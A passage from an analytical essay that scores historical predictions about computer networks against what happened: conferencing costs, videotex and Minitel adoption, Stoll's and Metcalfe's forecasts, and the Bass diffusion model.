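The forecast about cost looks like the best of the fourteen, but it partly described conditions in 1978. The book calculated the cost of sending a 221-word message, the average length of an entry on EIES. It came to between $0.45 and $1.08 through EIES, between $0.87 and $1.47 by mail among three people, and between $1.95 and $3.68 by telephone. By these figures, conferencing already cost less than the telephone and overlapped in cost with the mail. Turoff and Hiltz had gone further in 1977, arguing that with EIES at $8 an hour, ten people in the same building whose time was worth only $9 an hour would save money by typing to each other instead of meeting. Other systems cost more. The Institute for the Future spent $16.33 per user-hour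 on the computer and network for a conference of NASA researchers.

Whether conferencing was cheaper also depended on who was paying. The journalist Teresa Carpenter, who joined EIES in the summer of 1983, reported in *Reach Out and Access Someone* (*Village Voice*, 1983) that an account cost $75 a month plus $3 to $8 for each hour online. A stamp cost 20 cents then, so the monthly fee alone would have covered postage on 375 letters, a number few households write in a month.

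By 1994, the cost comparison favored e-mail for a large office. Belson cites an estimate of about $300 a year for each e-mail user, including equipment, training and support. That would pay the postage on roughly a thousand letters at 29 cents each, or four every working day. Paper, typing and delay added to the cost of mail, and the studies he cites put the full cost of mailing a four-page document at over three dollars.

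Almost nobody would dispute the prediction now. The price of a first-class stamp rose to 78 cents in July 2025, while sending one more e-mail costs nothing noticeable. But Belson wrongly expected long-distance telephone rates to rise. They fell until most American carriers stopped charging by distance.

### Television

Hiltz and Turoff expected conferencing to become a form of home entertainment that would cut into television. It became entertainment quickly. By 1983 CompuServe, a commercial service, had a "CB simulator" on which strangers chatted late at night under invented names. Carpenter tried it, was propositioned by a user called the Deadwood Kid, and concluded that the companies had misread their customers, who were more interested in talking to one another than in airline schedules or biorhythms. But CompuServe was too small to cut much into television. It had about 69,000 subscribers,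 while more than 80 million American homes had a television.

Belson's answer in 1994 was "a resounding no". A television cost a few hundred dollars and could last thirty years, while a computer cost far more and needed replacing every few years. Using a computer also required typing skill, whereas watching television took no skill. Television sets were also being used for video games, which he thought the authors probably hadn't foreseen.

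Belson considered whether networks might increase television viewing. Hiltz had distinguished three things a new medium can do to an old one: replace it (substitution), run alongside it (add-on) or stimulate more of it (expansion). In a 1984 study of EIES, she found that the system mostly ran alongside the telephone, although half of the heaviest users made fewer calls and a minority made more. Belson noticed that people posted schedules and episode lists in Usenet groups about television shows, which might well have led fans to watch more.

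The evidence since then is mixed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has surveyed how Americans spend their time every year since 2003, and television has stayed at roughly two and a half to three hours a day. Nielsen, which measures audiences, reported that in May 2025 streaming took a larger share of television viewing than broadcast and cable combined. Computer networks have therefore changed the television business a great deal but had little effect on how much people watch. The prediction was that people would give up programmes to talk to each other, and streaming is mostly television delivered another way, with little conversation. Time spent on social media and group chats seems to have come largely on top of viewing.

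### Groups of strangers with something in common

The prediction that conferencing would become a fundamental way to form groups has held up best. In 1994 Belson listed mailing lists for people interested in adoption, for poker players in the San Francisco Bay Area and for fans of the band Midnight Oil. Usenet had an estimated six million users. But only 82 of the 200 enthusiasts in his own survey belonged to a special interest group on a network. Belson was surprised and guessed that the volume of messages put people off. By 2020, Facebook said that more than 1.8 billion people used its Groups feature every month.

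Hiltz and Turoff were also right about the mechanism. In 1992, in another passage in Elon University's database, they summarized studies in which productivity gains came from talking to people whom users had discovered on the network, not people they already knew. A conference with a topic lets strangers find each other, which is hard to do by telephone because a caller needs to know whom to call.

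Insiders would not have found the forecast very surprising. J.C.R. Licklider had written in 1968 that online communities would be "communities not of common location, but of common interest". He was writing mainly about people in professional fields, and Hiltz and Turoff extended the idea to the general public.

### Disadvantaged people

The book's prediction of "major opportunities" for disadvantaged groups began as a list of questions in the January 1978 report. Hiltz asked whether conferencing could help homebound old people do part-time or volunteer work, prisoners study and get counselling, and physically disabled people train for jobs and take part in social life.

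Its supporters had a plausible mechanism. In a typed discussion, nobody can interrupt or see a speaker's sex, skin colour or wheelchair. Elaine Kerr, a sociologist who worked on EIES, told Carpenter that men and loud or senior people dominate ordinary meetings, and that computer meetings gave women and minorities a chance to voice their opinions. Hiltz described an experiment in which 24 groups on EIES decided what a person needs to survive in the Arctic. Groups with more women did better, but she admitted that nobody knew why.

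All of this applied only to people who were already online. More than 96 percent of the people CompuServe surveyed were men, and half of those had household incomes above $30,000. Peace groups found that some of the people they needed had no computer. In the early 1970s, a group of Berkeley leftists called Community Memory tried putting terminals in public places, but the machines kept breaking down.

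Belson counted the prediction as right based on individual cases, some of them impressive. Homeless members of Santa Monica's public network told other members that people looking for work needed showers, a laundry and lockers, and the city then provided all three. Randy Hammer, a blind high school student, read a newspaper for the first time after getting Internet access in August 1993. But we can't tell from these cases how many disadvantaged people benefited, or whether they gained more than everyone else. Belson also passed on a warning that poor people without access would fall further behind.

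A harder test is whether disadvantaged people caught up. In 2021 Pew Research Center found that 62 percent of American adults with a disability owned a desktop or laptop computer, against 81 percent of those without one. Phones have narrowed some gaps, and screen readers and captions have let people take part in much of ordinary life that had been closed to them. The prediction came true if "offer major opportunities" means that the opportunities exist, but it mostly didn't if the phrase means that disadvantaged people became "full members of the society", as the original sentence continues.

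### Was speed the only mistake?

Hiltz and Turoff admitted one major mistake in 1993, which was over-optimism about speed. In the preface to that year's revised edition of *The Network Nation* (Hiltz and Turoff, 1993), which Belson quotes, they explained that they had seen the benefits so readily that they "seriously underestimated the time it would take for it to spread". The edition also added a chapter on "superconnectivity". According to Elon University, they meant the ability to link large numbers of people whenever a task needs them, and they thought it could make a coordinated group five to ten times bigger, or more.

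The forecasts were wrong about more than speed, since some strict misses in the table do not become full hits under the lenient rule. The forecasts about organizations and the telephone do, but the forecast of saved travel does not. Hiltz already had reason to doubt that forecast by 1984, when most of her users reported no change in the professional meetings they attended. The television forecast is only a partial hit after nearly fifty years.

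They were also partly wrong about which kind of system would spread. Their 1978 report distinguished two schools. The electronic mail school wanted one general system that would suit most people. The conferencing school, their own, wanted a different communication structure for each kind of problem, with voting, indexes or models built in. Offices chose mail, and in Belson's survey only about 13 percent of respondents had conferencing facilities at work, even among people keen enough to answer it. NJIT, Turoff's university, reports that development of the EIES software stopped in the late 1990s for lack of funding, just as the public was coming online. The conferencing school was partly right in the long run, because reaction buttons, polls and moderators are all structures of the kind Turoff wanted, though the companies that added them usually cared more about holding users' attention than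 about improving decisions.

The report was also wrong about hardware. It predicted that cheap microprocessors would not bring about the experiments its seven authors wanted, because conferencing needed a centralized system and a critical mass of users. It was right about critical mass, but users arrived through personal computers that they had often bought for something else, and might have arrived even later without them. In 1993 Hiltz and Turoff acknowledged the personal computer as the new foundation for their network nation.

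None of the fourteen predictions is about a harm. Belson found harms anyway and had to fit them under headings about impacts and relationships. He described "flaming", abusive outbursts that are rare face to face, and a New York psychiatrist who posed for a long time as a disabled woman and won the trust of disabled women. Hiltz and Turoff's excuse for the error about speed may also explain this gap, since they were judging the medium by what it had done for them and for the volunteers on their system. They did know about some of the risks, because the January 1978 report has sections on privacy, censorship and legal liability, which it treats as subjects for research.

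## Claims about what networks could do and what people would use them for

Hiltz and Turoff had a working conferencing system to study when they made their predictions. Ten years earlier, J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor had little more than one good meeting to draw on. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), they set out what they thought people would do with a network like the ARPANET, which Taylor's ARPA office was about to build. Two studies from the Institute for the Future later did the same for households. Paul Baran listed thirty home information services in 1971, and John Tydeman and colleagues described the wired home of 1998 in a 1982 report on teletext and videotex.

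### Linked consoles

Doug Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, held the meeting to review one of his projects. The participants sat around six television monitors. Anyone could move a pointer on the screens with a mouse, and speakers could open the files behind their outlines when a listener wanted more detail. Licklider and Taylor thought the group had done a week's work in two days. Although everyone was in the same room, the two men were sure the computer would have served people thousands of miles apart just as well.

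Licklider and Taylor's explanation was that people communicate by comparing models of whatever they are discussing. They suggested that a telephone call falls short mainly because the callers have no shared diagram to point at and change. A network of computers would give them one. Many communications engineers wanted computers to store and forward messages, but Licklider and Taylor wrote that this function was "not the one we have in mind". They expected people to link their files to a colleague's instead of sending letters and telegrams. People would seldom telephone or "make a purely business trip".

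Licklider and Taylor were right that people would use the network to communicate, but people mostly used email, which spread over the ARPANET from 1972. Email stores messages and forwards them, an approach Licklider and Taylor had set aside. Clark, Field and Richards (2010) note in *Computer networks and the Internet* that email and other simple tools still dominated well into the 1990s, while elaborate tools for working together matured slowly. Documents that several people can edit at once, probably the nearest thing to linked consoles, became common only after Google released its version in 2006.

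Licklider and Taylor were also fairly good on cost. They estimated $16 per user-hour, assuming each person was at the console for about forty hours a month. They set a target for the price of processing to fall from $5 an hour to under 65 cents in six years. If storage had become cheaper at the same rate and nothing else had changed, the total would have been about $9. EIES cost $8 an hour in 1977, three years after the target date, though some other systems cost twice as much.

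Licklider and Taylor also imagined OLIVER, a program that would act for its owner on the network. It would record what its owner read and bought and whose opinion the owner cared about, and it would handle small matters by itself. Companies were collecting this kind of information by the 2000s, mostly to sell advertising. Software that runs errands for its owner stayed rare until the AI assistants of the 2020s. Licklider and Taylor gave no date for OLIVER, so the strict rule does not apply to it.

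### Baran's thirty services

Baran seems to have been thinking about home shopping since 1966. In a 2001 interview that Clark and colleagues quote, he recalled telling a marketing conference that people would shop by television. A customer who wanted a drill would select hardware, then tools, then two likely drills, and press a button to see the consumer union's verdict. His recollection is weak evidence of what he said, because it came 35 years later, when Web shops already worked that way. The 1971 list is stronger evidence because it was written down at the time.

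Baran drew up the list for a Delphi study. Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), a consultants' report for the Canadian government, says the telephone company AT&T paid some $250,000 for the Delphi study, though the Institute recalls a grant from ARPA. The panel's market estimates for each service added up to a new industry that would start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year.

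Baran's list includes banking, store catalogues, grocery orders, ticket reservations, weather forecasts and films from a video library. Someone looking for a Japanese restaurant could see menus and prices and book a table. The "dedicated newspaper" would print only what its reader had asked for. Tolomia, in *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were*, credits Nicholas Negroponte's 1995 idea of a "Daily Me" with anticipating today's personalized feeds, but Baran had described something close to it 24 years earlier. In Baran's version the reader chose the news in advance, whereas most feeds now select items based on what people click on.

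The Institute published the page in tribute after Baran died in 2011. One of its research directors shared it on Boing Boing in a post titled *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971*, and a reader scored the page "30 of 30".

That score is too generous. Nearly every item was something people could already get by telephone, by post or on paper, so Baran was mostly predicting that familiar services would move to a network. That was reasonable to expect in 1971, but not very surprising. He also described the wrong equipment for several items. For example, he thought letters would travel between home fax machines and a "librarian computer" would quote a price for faxing a book. The computer that joins a meeting as a partner, answering factual questions and extrapolating trends, took about fifty years to arrive.

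Lists like this are also hard to get wrong. In 1970 the Stanford Research Institute compiled some 400 possible services, gave no probabilities, and warned that many might never exist. Such a list can fail only by leaving things out, and this one missed pay television and videotex. Hough, who had worked on it, reported nine years later that most of the business services existed and almost none of the home ones did. Baran wrote in 1975 that not much had come of his own list of thirty services.

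Another Boing Boing reader made the best argument against giving Baran's list a perfect score, which is that none of its services lets people create anything. The list includes household messages, but only as replacements for the letter, the answering machine and the secretary. No service lets strangers talk to each other or lets a household publish something.

### Right use, wrong system

In a 1982 report funded by the National Science Foundation, Tydeman and colleagues forecast that by 1998 people would use teletext and videotex to send messages, find information, shop, monitor things remotely and do simple computing. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* (2014) judged that a fair description of how people use the Internet. Tydeman and colleagues also wrote that the systems would carry "a stream of information out of the home" about what its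 occupants liked and did. That was a better forecast than home shopping, because hardly anyone was promoting the systems as a way to collect such information.

Videotex itself, however, did badly. Companies had forecast that between 4 and 25 million American homes would have videotex by 1990, but according to *The Market for New Residential Services* about one million did. Knight-Ridder closed its videotex service, Viewtron, in 1986.

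The table covers the main uses in the three forecasts. Under "forecast", 1968 stands for Licklider and Taylor, 1971 for Baran and 1982 for the Tydeman report.

| Use | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 1968, 1971, 1982 | Email on the ARPANET from 1972, common in American homes by about 2000 |
| Shopping | 1971, 1982 | Web shops from the mid-1990s, about a sixth of US retail sales by 2025 |
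| Banking | 1971, 1982 | Web banking from the mid-1990s, now routine |
| Films and music on demand | 1971, 1982 | Late: licensed music downloads and film streaming spread in the 2000s |
| Custom news | 1971, 1982 | Personalized Web pages in the 1990s, feeds from the mid-2000s |
| Watching over the home from a distance | 1982 | Late: common in the 2010s |
| Software that acts for its owner | 1968 | Very late: the 2020s, and still partial |
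| Automatic grocery orders | 1982 | Late and partial: Amazon offered repeat deliveries from 2007, but few people let a computer pick the brand |
| Routine electronic referenda | 1982 | No, although Estonians have been able to vote online in elections since 2005 |

The grocery forecast was that the home computer would order two rolls of paper towels a week and a 25-pound bag of potatoes every other week, then learn which brand the family preferred and look for the best price. Engineers could have built most of that by 1998, but it was less convenient than it looked, because the amount of potatoes a household eats varies and an unwanted 25-pound bag is a nuisance. Electronic referenda needed changes in the law and considerable public trust, as well as terminals.

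Tydeman and colleagues' forecast could be defended as right about the system too. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reports that they also used "videotex" for all systems that bring electronic information into the home, which would include the Web. But Walton also reports that they expected most homes to reach videotex through a television or telephone, and advertising revenue to determine how fast it spread. A newspaper company that read the study in 1982 would have learned that its readers would one day want news, shopping and messages by wire, but not that it should wait for the personal computer, so it might have built another Viewtron.

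Forecasters who expected the wrong system also missed some uses. A videotex operator decided which pages its computer would store. The Tydeman team therefore expected new careers for "information brokers", who would find people the best deal on a used car, and for gatekeepers, who would watch politicians and release information to subscribers. On the Web anybody could put up a page, so comparison sites and unpaid enthusiasts did much of this work.

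The same thing happened in the 1990s with interactive television. Flower's *Interactive Television* (1995) describes announcements from "a year or two ago" of 500 channels, with films, shopping and banking on demand. Time Warner opened a trial in Orlando in December 1994 and shut it in 1997. All those uses later arrived over the Internet. *When Media Are New* (2010), by John Carey and Martin Elton, gives the older example of the fax machine, which had several false starts after the first demonstrations in the mid-nineteenth century. Carey and Elton, who had studied such services since the 1970s, conclude that a product can fail even if its underlying concept later succeeds. The claims about use held up because people already wanted to shop, bank and watch films, and continued to want to. Whether a particular system spreads depends on prices, technical standards and who is willing to lose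 money first, all of which can change within a few years.

### Why forecasters underrated conversation

In 1967 Larry Roberts, who led the design of the ARPANET, listed five uses for it, including a message service, which he called "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Videotex planners had a similar view of home use. *Videotex Systems and Services* (Bloom, Hanson and colleagues, 1980), a US government report, described a television set that gave its owner "access to hundreds of 'pages' of selected information".

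Users often preferred games and conversation to the uses forecasters had expected. On Britain's Prestel, according to Hough's report, games brought in the most money at first, and encyclopedia-style information came far behind. In an early French trial in Strasbourg, users discovered that they could message each other through a channel meant for asking the operator for help. Chat services, many of them erotic, later became some of the biggest earners on Minitel. In America, CompuServe users who chatted late at night had shown the same preference for conversation.

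Funders' interests are part of the explanation. Clark and colleagues point out that early advocates of networks kept to scientific and scholarly work, which made a compelling case for funding. An official could estimate the cost of writing the same program twice much more easily than the value of a conversation between two researchers. Videotex investors had their own reasons, since newspaper companies had pages to sell and telephone companies already sold phone calls.

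Inventors also tended to picture one person at one machine. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, a desk that would store a researcher's documents and the links between them, but he did not connect it to other desks. Engelbart's 132-page report of 1962 on using computers to augment the intellect first discusses teamwork on page 105, as a "bonus feature that wasn't easily foreseen". He had found it by letting several people use a computer together. Licklider and Taylor, too, knew the few groups of researchers who already shared a computer every day, which may be why they foresaw more than Roberts did.

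Market trials were biased against messaging as well. A message service is useless until the people one wants to reach have it, whereas a weather page is useful even to the first subscriber. Suppose a town has 100,000 households, a trial gives terminals to 200 of them at random, and each household has 100 others it would like to write to. On average, only 0.2 of those 100 would have a terminal. Most households in the trial would have nobody to write to, and the researchers would accurately report that messaging was unpopular. To avoid this bias, they would have had to connect whole groups of friends or, like CompuServe, let strangers meet.

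Email users wrote to each other and needed no publisher, so few companies had a reason to advertise email or commission a study of it. Carey and Elton observe that email was introduced without hype.

### Clifford Stoll on shopping

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer in Berkeley who had become famous for catching a hacker, had been online for about twenty years when *Newsweek* published his column "The Internet? Bah!" on 27 February 1995. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (The 1995 Blog, 2018) says that people keep rediscovering the column to scoff at it, and that *Newsweek* itself later went over it with a red pen.

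Stoll's best-known criticism was of the promise of online shopping. In the passage quoted in Elon University's database, he asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole Internet did in a month. He said the network had no trustworthy way to send money and, even if it had one, would still lack salespeople.

Stoll's comparison with the mall and his remark about money were both about the present, and the comparison may well have been true. In September 1995 two Berkeley graduate students showed that they could break the encryption in Netscape, the leading browser, in under a minute. But Stoll had treated a temporary weakness as a lasting one, and Netscape soon fixed the fault.

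In his point about salespeople, Stoll made a forecast and gave a mechanism for it, but he was wrong. Amazon opened to the public that July and let customers review the books, and shoppers were happy to take advice from other shoppers. Stoll had missed the same thing as the videotex planners, although he had spent two decades talking to people online.

However, Stoll was also answering the claim that stores would become obsolete, and he was right about that. More than four-fifths of American retail spending still happens offline, so a reader who took the enthusiasts literally would have been more wrong than one who believed Stoll for the next five years.

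His other claims did better than his reputation suggests:

- He complained of a "wasteland of unfiltered data", with no editors to say what was worth reading, as Poynter (2015) quotes him. Search engines made the data easier to find, but the complaint has lasted.
- Gizmodo's *The Internet?* reprints his comparison of online talk to citizens band radio, "complete with handles, harrasment, and anonymous threats". Those problems haven't gone away.
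- He said that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher. The Tydeman report had expected families to decide on their children's electronic schooling by 1998, with a shift away from the traditional school. Stoll was right.
- He said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. American newspapers sold about 58 million copies on a weekday in 1995 and about 21 million in 2022, digital subscriptions included. Stoll was mostly wrong.

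He admitted the mistake about shopping in 2010 and called the column a howler.

### Robert Metcalfe's collapse

Robert Metcalfe had much better technical credentials. He had co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building, and founded 3Com to sell it. In December 1995 he predicted in *InfoWorld*, a trade magazine, that the Internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". His reasons included overloaded lines, weak security and service providers who couldn't cover their costs.

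Metcalfe's prediction that the Internet would collapse in 1996 was a capability claim with a date, and it failed under both the strict and the lenient rule. The Internet kept growing through 1996 and has never collapsed as a whole. At a conference in April 1997, Metcalfe blended his column with liquid and ate it, as he had promised to do if he was wrong.

Metcalfe was right that the network was fragile. In August 1996 America Online, then the largest service provider, went down for about 19 hours. Even if all of its roughly six million subscribers had wanted to be online the whole time, they would have lost about 114 million hours, compared with the billion-hour outages Metcalfe had warned of. Two weeks after he ate the column, a misconfigured router at one small provider disrupted traffic across much of the Internet for several hours. Such failures still happen, and they are usually local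 or short.

Providers were already spending heavily on capacity because they were gaining customers so quickly. There's little sign that Metcalfe's column made them spend more, though he could have argued that it did. He correctly identified most of the network's weak points but assumed they would all fail at once, before anyone could fix them.

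## Claims about how many people would adopt, and when

Forecasts of adoption should be the easiest to score, because most of them give a number and a date. Research firms sold such forecasts to telephone companies and publishers, which wanted them before spending money on computers and cable. *When Media Are New*, by John Carey and Martin Elton, lists six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s of how many American households would subscribe to videotex in 1990. The median forecast was about 9 million, roughly one household in ten, but the actual number was about 1 million. The six forecasts were too high by factors of about 7 to more than 20. The lowest forecast in *The Market for New Residential Services*, 4 million, was four times too high.

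Even the 1 million figure partly reflects a change of definition. When videotex companies started up in North America, they insisted that their product was different from CompuServe, which sent plain text without colour or graphics. Once videotex was failing, its supporters began counting CompuServe and similar services as videotex, which made the number of subscribers look better.

The services that fitted the original meaning did far worse, according to the Commerce Department agency NTIA (1988). Viewtron had about 3,000 local subscribers in Florida when it closed in 1986, after an investment of some $40 million. Another 17,000 customers around the country used a text-only version on their own personal computers, so about six in seven Viewtron customers never saw the colour graphics that Knight-Ridder had built the service around. Gateway, in Los Angeles, also reached about 3,000 subscribers,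 and Keyfax, in a Chicago suburb, signed up about 100. By the original definition, adoption in 1990 was close to zero.

British forecasters had already made the same mistake with Prestel. They talked of 100,000 customers by 1980, but it had about 10,000 that year, and most of them were in businesses rather than homes.

### Forty percent of American homes

Press accounts of the 1982 report by John Tydeman and colleagues give different dates for similar levels of videotex adoption. According to a *New York Times* story that Pleasant (1982) circulated to a mailing list in *HUMAN-NETS Digest V5 #73*, 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Walton gives close to 40 percent by the early 1990s.

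The two accounts can both be right, because Walton's figure counts households that "could use" teletext, the one-way service. The forecast for videotex is therefore 40 percent of households by about 2000. Teletext needed only a decoder on the television set, and Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex or teletext?* (1982) reports that analysts at a New York conference that year expected costs and regulation to favour it at first. Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) reports a third forecast, by the Tydeman team, that the number of homes with two-way cable television would grow from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990.

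The forecasts for the early 1990s failed. American broadcasters had mostly given up on teletext by then. Two-way cable had reached about 300,000 homes in 1983, according to Baer's *Information Technologies in the Home*. But cable companies soon dropped most of their interactive services, and they didn't offer two-way connections on a large scale until cable modems arrived in the late 1990s.

The forecast for 2000 did much better, if the Internet counts. Commerce Department surveys found these shares of American households with Internet access:

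| Date | Households online |
|---|---|
| October 1997 | 18.6 percent |
| December 1998 | 26.2 percent |
| August 2000 | 41.5 percent |
| September 2001 | 50.4 percent |
| October 2003 | 54.7 percent |

There is a fair case for counting it. The Tydeman report defined videotex broadly enough to include CompuServe and The Source, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982), and people used both from home computers. According to Pew Research Center, the report also said that in 1998 the service might not be in every home but was "probably in a neighbor's home". If online homes had been scattered at random that year, a family with four near neighbours would have had about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them was online (1 − 0.738⁴).

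But the forecast came out right partly because two errors cancelled. Tydeman and colleagues expected too much growth in home services in the 1980s and too little after the Web took off in the mid-1990s, when adoption caught up with the forecast within about five years. A publisher who trusted the forecast and started a service in 1982 would have lost money for more than a decade before adoption reached the predicted level.

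Lauren Weinstein, a sceptic who had free teletext equipment at home as part of a project, replied on the same mailing list within days. Weinstein wrote that the 40 percent could be "flipped over", since it meant that most homes would have no such service in 2000. This was also right, because it restated the same forecast. Weinstein's other objections were more useful. They were that few trials had charged their users, so nobody knew how many would pay, that households would not want to tie up their only telephone line, and that advertisers wanted more than a few lines of text. All of this fits what happened to videotex over the next five years. The doubt about advertising no longer holds, because advertisers now pay for a large part of the Web, but Weinstein was writing about the crude screens of 1982.

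### Too many Picturephones and too few mobile phones

In the 1960s AT&T forecast that one million Picturephones, its telephones with a small screen and camera, would be in use by 1980 and two million by 1985. Hardly anybody bought one. The planners had assumed that people needed to see each other. Elton (1991) explains in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* that laboratory studies later showed a picture added much less to a conversation than the planners had assumed, but companies had already committed too much money to act on the findings. Video calls did become common, on laptops and mobile phones, about thirty years later than AT&T had forecast.

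In the early 1980s AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey how many people would use mobile phones in 2000. McKinsey forecast 900,000 worldwide. The actual number of subscribers that year was about 740 million, roughly 800 times the forecast, with 106 million in the United States alone. AT&T left the business, then returned in 1992 by buying a third of McCaw, a mobile phone company, for $3.8 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $12.6 billion for the rest. The most expensive mistake about adoption in this period was therefore an underestimate. Carey and Elton think the consultants saw the mobile phone too narrowly, as a tool for emergency calls.

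### The chance that nobody wants it

All six videotex forecasters assumed that videotex would succeed. Carey and Elton say they know of no published forecast that predicted the failure of a new communications product, although most such products fail. Elton called this the key problem in an earlier paper. Forecasters have to estimate the probability that a product will find any significant demand before they estimate how many people will use it in year ten.

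Carey and Elton's formula keeps the two questions apart. In symbols,

D(m) = Σ p(n) × d(m | n)

where D(m) is the expected demand in period m, p(n) is the probability that the product takes off in period n, and d(m | n) is the demand in period m if it took off in period n. The sum runs over every possible take-off period. In words, the forecaster lists the years in which the product might take off, works out what demand would be in the target year in each case, multiplies each figure by the chance of that case, and adds the results. (Demand before take-off is small enough to ignore.) The probabilities need not add up to one. Whatever is left over is the chance that the product never takes off.

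Suppose that in 1982 a forecaster gives videotex a 20 percent chance of taking off in 1985 and reaching 20 million homes by 1990, a 20 percent chance of taking off in 1988 and reaching 10 million by 1990, and a 60 percent chance of not taking off by 1990. The expected number for 1990 is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 0, or 6 million homes. The most likely outcome is close to zero, and none of the three cases gives 6 million, so a company that builds for 6 million homes will have built too much or too little.

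Carey and Elton give a simpler example. A forecaster thinks a product has a 0.8 chance of success and will sell 100 units in a given year if it succeeds and none if it fails. A forecast of 100 ignores the possibility of failure. A forecast of 80 is right on average, but will look 20 percent too low if the product succeeds. So forecasters who are right on average must underestimate the products that succeed. Carey and Elton add that real forecasts are so rough that the effect hardly matters in practice. But it matters a good deal to anyone who judges forecasters by their record with famous successes.

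A published forecast is usually one rising curve, and a reader can't tell whether it assumes the technology will succeed. A curve that reaches 9 million homes in 1990 could mean 9 million if videotex succeeds, or 9 million after allowing for the chance that it doesn't. The range among the six forecasts didn't settle this, because it showed disagreement about how successful videotex would be, and all six forecasters could wrongly agree that it would succeed.

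Investment is also poor evidence that a product will succeed. If a success would earn ten times what a failure would cost, a company with enough money can sensibly back any product with a little more than a one in ten chance. Newspaper companies may therefore have been rational to try videotex even if they thought it would probably fail.

### The S-curve and the Bass model

Forecasters who plotted the total number of users over time usually drew an S-shaped curve. In the account that the sociologist Everett Rogers made standard, a few adventurous people adopt a new product first. Adoption speeds up as others copy them, then slows once most of the people who want the product have it. Take-off is the point where the curve turns sharply upward.

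In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, put this into an equation. Bass assumed that people who haven't yet adopted respond to two influences. One comes from outside, such as advertising, and stays the same each year. The other is word of mouth, which strengthens as more people adopt. Write M for the number who will ever adopt, N for the number who have adopted so far, a for the strength of outside influence and b for the strength of word of mouth. Then

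new adopters this year = (a + b × N/M) × (M − N)

The left bracket is the chance that a person who hasn't yet adopted will do so this year, and the right bracket is the number of such people. With M = 100 million households, a = 0.03 and b = 0.38, the product gains 3 million households in its first year and 4 million in its second. Yearly gains peak at about 11 million in the eighth year, when a little over half of the eventual buyers have it, and then shrink.

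The equation fits the history of many successful products quite well, but it's much less useful before a product takes off. A second product with a market of only 25 million households, a = 0.12 and b = 0.52, would also gain 3 million households in its first year and 4 million in its second. In the third year it would gain 4.8 million, against 5.3 million for the product with the larger market, a difference that ordinary errors in sales figures could hide. By the eighth year the first product would have reached 59 million households, while the second would have stopped at 25 million. The estimates become stable only when the data include the peak year, as Bass and two co-authors conceded in a review, and by then the forecast is no longer needed.

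Bass's original model also rests on five assumptions, which Rogers listed:

- The number of potential buyers stays the same.
- The product spreads independently of other new products.
- The product itself doesn't change.
- Changes in price and advertising have no effect on its spread.
- There is always enough of it to buy.

Home networks violated at least the first four assumptions. Videotex lost its customers to another product, the personal computer. In 1982 people used personal computers mostly for spreadsheets and games, and every new use brought in new potential buyers. Later researchers relaxed these assumptions, which made the model more complicated, but they still lacked early data.

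Actual growth often departed from the S-curve as well. Cable television reached 10 percent of American homes in 1973, after about twenty years, and had passed 55 percent by 1990. Satellites had made it cheap to send channels to local cable companies, so viewers had much more to watch. A forecaster who fitted a curve in 1972 would have taken cable for a minor service close to its ceiling. CB radio, by contrast, spread as a fad and then faded.

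Many forecasters made up for the missing data by using the sales curve of an earlier product, such as television. Roger Hough used this method for Telidon, the Canadian version of videotex, but warned that it could give only an upper limit. The products with long sales records are the ones that succeeded, so a forecaster who uses their curves is again assuming that the new product will succeed.

### Why Minitel spread

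France's videotex service was the exception. The French telephone administration opened it in 1983 after trials in 1981. According to NTIA, the administration had placed 120,000 Minitel terminals by the end of 1983, 1.3 million by the end of 1985 and 3.7 million by May 1988. About two-thirds of them were in homes, which works out to roughly 2.4 million, or one French household in nine.

This is roughly the share that the median American forecaster expected for the United States by 1990. The difference is that the French got their first terminal free, while Viewtron's customers had to pay $600 or more.

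Videotex companies elsewhere could not get past a circular problem, which Lockhart (1983) describes in *The Advertiser's Place in the Evolution of Videotex*. Manufacturers wouldn't mass-produce cheap terminals without a large market, and households wouldn't buy expensive terminals for a service they knew little about. Advertisers could have covered some of the cost, but they were waiting for the households. Lockhart sent a survey to 99 advertisers that had tried videotex and found that they wanted it in more than 20 percent of homes. Tydeman and colleagues had relied on advertising as the "key driving force", but advertisers who were waiting for a fifth of homes to join could do little to bring in that first fifth.

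Free terminals got the French past this problem, but people also needed a use for them from the first day. The telephone administration put the national directory on the system, which was useful at once because the printed directories were out of date. In 1987, 93 percent of homes with a Minitel used the electronic directory regularly. Once several hundred thousand homes had terminals, other companies had a reason to offer services, and by the end of 1987 there were more than 7,300 services. Most needed no subscription. The user typed a short name, the charge went onto the telephone bill, and the administration passed part of it to the company. In 1987 the administration collected about $510 million in videotex revenue and paid about $240 million of that to the providers.

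"Subsidy" may be slightly the wrong word for the free terminals, because the administration expected to recover its investment. It put that investment at $309 per terminal, including distribution and the network. It expected to earn or save $92 a year on each terminal and spend $22 on upkeep, which would recover the investment in about 4.4 years (309 ÷ 70). These are the administration's own figures, which count savings on printed directories and operators and apparently leave out interest. Even if recovery took twice as long, a state telephone monopoly could wait, because it already had nearly every French household as a customer. Knight-Ridder had no such position and closed Viewtron after less than three years.

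The number of terminals also makes the system look more popular than it was. American newspaper publishers who studied it in 1987 found that half the people who tried the main pay services stopped using them within two months, and that fewer than 10 percent of users produced more than half the traffic. A company that had to sell terminals would probably have reached far fewer homes.

NTIA officials thought the United States could have had its own Minitel, and they blamed its absence on the federal court that had supervised the break-up of AT&T and barred the local Bell telephone companies from most information services. LINK Resources, a research firm, disagreed. It argued that American printed directories and directory assistance worked well, so a free electronic directory would have solved a problem that few Americans had. The courts lifted the ban in 1991 and no American Minitel followed,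 which favours LINK's view. But many of the likeliest customers had bought personal computers by then, so this is weaker evidence than if the ban had ended earlier.

### Who ordered the forecasts, and how forecasters made them

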